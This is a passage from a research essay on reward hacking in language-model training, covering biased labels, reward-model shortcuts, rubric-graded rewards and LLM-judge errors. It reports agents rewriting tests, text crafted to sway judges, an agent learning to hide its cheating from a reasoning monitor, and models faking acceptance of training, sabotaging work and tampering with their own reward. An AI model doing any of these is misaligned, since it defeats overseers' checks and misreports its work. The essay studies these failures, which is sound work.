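| The reward model | The labels barely favour the feature, or don't favour it at all, but the reward model uses it as a stand-in for quality | Jargon and vagueness; most of the length bias on WebGPT; probably "galactic" |
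| The test | The evaluator applies its rule correctly, and the policy passes in an unintended way | The boat race; code written only to satisfy its tests |

Bharadwaj and colleagues separated the first two faults by comparing people and reward models on the same counterfactual pairs. The reward models had copied a real human preference for structure, but their error on vagueness did not come from people.

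When the labels contain an unwanted preference, a better reward model makes the problem worse because it reproduces that preference more faithfully. More labels from the same people don't help. Developers have to change the labels, for example by asking experts, telling annotators to disregard layout, or reversing labels they judge to be wrong, as Movva and colleagues did with Arena's votes on refusals. They may also decide that the preference is legitimate and leave it alone.

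When the reward model is at fault, the annotators' judgement is sound but training has failed to capture it. Adding pairs that contradict the shortcut can help, as can subtracting a direction from the reward model's activations. Deng and Yang (2024) call this failure "data-induced reward hacking" and connect it with earlier work on spurious correlations in classifiers. The term is useful because the preference for length is already in the reward model before the policy is trained, so the policy, unlike the agent in the boat race, need not discover anything.

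A more general remedy is to limit what the reward model can use. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, which passes each response through a narrow internal representation trained to keep what helps predict people's choices and discard as much else as possible. Responses that exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in this representation, far from the starting model's responses, and a penalty on that distance discourages the policy from writing them. The narrow representation should filter out features that fit the labels only by accident in a few pairs. In principle, it would still keep a feature such as length, which helps predict the choices throughout the data.

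When the policy exploits a test, new preference labels or a better reward model won't help. Developers have to write a better test, keep the policy from changing it, or monitor how the policy arrives at its answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues had a language model read a coding agent's reasoning and flag cheating. This caught more cheating than monitoring the agent's actions alone. But when they also trained the agent against this monitor, it could learn to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and go on cheating.

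Style is easier to penalize in this respect, because a policy can hide its bullet points from the detector only by removing them from the answer. The policy may still replace them with another habit, as happened in the counselling experiments.

Some cases are hard to classify. The goblins could be a case of faulty labels or a faulty reward model, depending on how OpenAI built the Nerdy reward, and neither fault explains why they spread to other personalities. The GPT-4o update may involve both faulty labels and a poor balance between reward signals.

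### Rewards that a program can check

Wang and colleagues' survey helps to show what changes when a program marks the answers, as it can in mathematics and programming. It sorts reward hacking into four levels, according to what the policy exploits:

- surface features of the answer, such as length, flattery and formatting
- the gap between the answer and the reasoning, as when a model guesses the answer and makes up a derivation
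- the evaluator, as when an answer contains text designed to sway an LLM judge
- the environment, as when an agent rewrites the tests or suppresses the error log

Prompt-irrelevant preferences are surface-level, and checkable rewards largely avoid them. A program that compares a final answer with the number 42 gives no bonus for bold type, and the correct number depends entirely on the question. Training with this kind of reward doesn't encourage a policy to open every reply with "Okay", though the policy may keep that habit if it started with it.

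But these rewards apply only where an answer can be graded, and they depend only on the grade. Wang and colleagues observe that a faithful derivation and a lucky guess with an invented explanation earn the same reward. An agent that must make a program pass its tests can change the tests so that they always pass. These failures are harder to notice than a list in a condolence letter, because the output may look as it should.

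Length bias also returns when a learned model does some of the scoring. Developers sometimes use reward models that score each step of a solution instead of only the result. Zheng and colleagues, whom the survey cites, found that such models gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

Wang and colleagues go further and present reward hacking as a natural, even inevitable, consequence of compressing complicated human aims into a simple score and then training a model hard to maximize it. The results of Gao and colleagues support a weaker claim. Quality did eventually decline, but larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A developer who stopped near the peak kept most of the benefit, though in practice developers may not be able to tell where the peak is.

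### Rubrics graded by a language model

For questions without a checkable answer, many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria written for each prompt. One criterion might be "mentions that the patient should stop taking the drug". An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Because the criteria are specific to the prompt, rubrics seem to directly address the problem of prompt-irrelevant preferences.

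Rubrics only partly solve the problem because writing thousands of specific ones is hard. Yang and colleagues point out that many criteria are generic templates that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized" or "uses clear language". A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" wherever that criterion appears, whatever the answer contains, so the written criterion recreates the bonus for lists.

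The judge can add its own preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

and treats reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. In this formula the bias depends on the response but not on the prompt, so it closely resembles the prompt-free reward that Mao and colleagues tried to measure. The fit isn't perfect, because the paper lists sycophancy among the biases, and agreement depends on the prompt.

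*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement with the training judge had to come from the judging.

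Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its judge and calculated what share all three panel members rejected.

| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's apparent progress was false. The weak judge made three kinds of error about equally often: it accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted a related but different point. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

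The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judges' scores kept rising to the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, though the researchers ran each configuration only once.

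A strong judge did not solve the other problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

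The judges without a rubric may have their own biases. But LLM judges have usually been biased towards long, heavily formatted answers, and here they favoured the shorter ones, so this bias can't explain the result.

The rubrics suggest an explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, including disclaimers and formatting, while 8.6% went to whether the answer was correct or left out things it shouldn't contain. During training, satisfaction of the first kind of criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer mentions than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. A policy rewarded mainly for inclusion will include more, and a standard disclaimer can go into almost any medical answer. The evidence is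 correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric.

Errors in judging, which correspond to a faulty reward model, can be fixed with a better judge, but the stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used for checking cost 20 times as much as the one they trained against. Gaps in the rubric, which correspond to faulty labels, require a better rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing these gaps before training starts instead of trying to limit the damage later.

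Yang and colleagues' method ignores part of the rubric at each step but leaves the rubric's wording unchanged. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation and the method drops each with a probability of one half, it drops all three together only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same summary. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together removes that reward half the time. Yang and colleagues also found that this version did better in both domains and at every model size.

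The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguish between a policy's answers, did worse than no intervention on medical questions. The researchers suspect that the policy was learning to exploit these criteria.

### Bad style or misalignment

Whether an assistant that writes too many lists belongs in the same category as an agent that rewrites its own tests depends partly on what misalignment means. If the word covers any behaviour that training has strengthened against the developers' intentions, then padding and goblins are mild examples. If it means that a model pursues aims of its own, most of the cases about style provide no evidence for it. A policy can acquire a habit because high-scoring answers happened to contain it, without representing the reward model. Gao and colleagues didn't expect the models in their experiments to manipulate the reward deliberately,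 because the models weren't capable enough, but they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

An auditing experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 is the best evidence that a model's habits of style can be part of a more general tendency to seek high scores from reward models. To test whether auditors could find a hidden objective, the researchers taught a model about quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited quirks that it had been taught about but that training had never rewarded, which a collection of separate habits wouldn't explain. It behaved as though it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three discovered the objective.

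The result shows what is possible more than what usually happens, because the researchers deliberately told the model about the quirks, whereas an ordinary policy receives only the scores. But research on reward-model biases is public, and some of it will probably be in future models' training text, so the set-up may become less artificial.

Other results from 2025 are more alarming, but they concern cheating on tasks, not style. Wang and colleagues' survey describes two of them. Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of low-stakes reward hacking, and the models then exploited rewards in new settings and, in some cases, misbehaved in unrelated ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to cheat in a real training set-up for coding was associated with pretending to accept training, cooperating with malicious goals and sabotage. The survey also describes a study in which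 Denison and colleagues trained assistants on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Success with the easy ways made the models more likely to use the serious ones, and some models tampered with their own reward without being trained to do so.

Cheating might plausibly spread further than a preference for lists, because a model that learns to cheat is learning to act against a request it understands. For example, a programmer who asks for working code obviously doesn't want the tests rewritten. A list rarely contradicts anything the user said, and many users like lists. Flattery lies between the two, since telling users that their false beliefs are true works against what they need. Even cheating doesn't always spread, as Anthropic found when it trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks.

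The present evidence justifies concern about how developers detect habits such as favoring bullet points, but not treating those habits as a warning that a model will sabotage its user's work. The same kind of training produced both padded answers and GPT-4o's harmful validation of its users, and in both cases the developers' scores looked good at the time.

A direct test would be to train a model against an ordinary reward model with known stylistic biases, without telling it about those biases, and then check whether it cheats more on unrelated tasks. None of the experiments described here did that.
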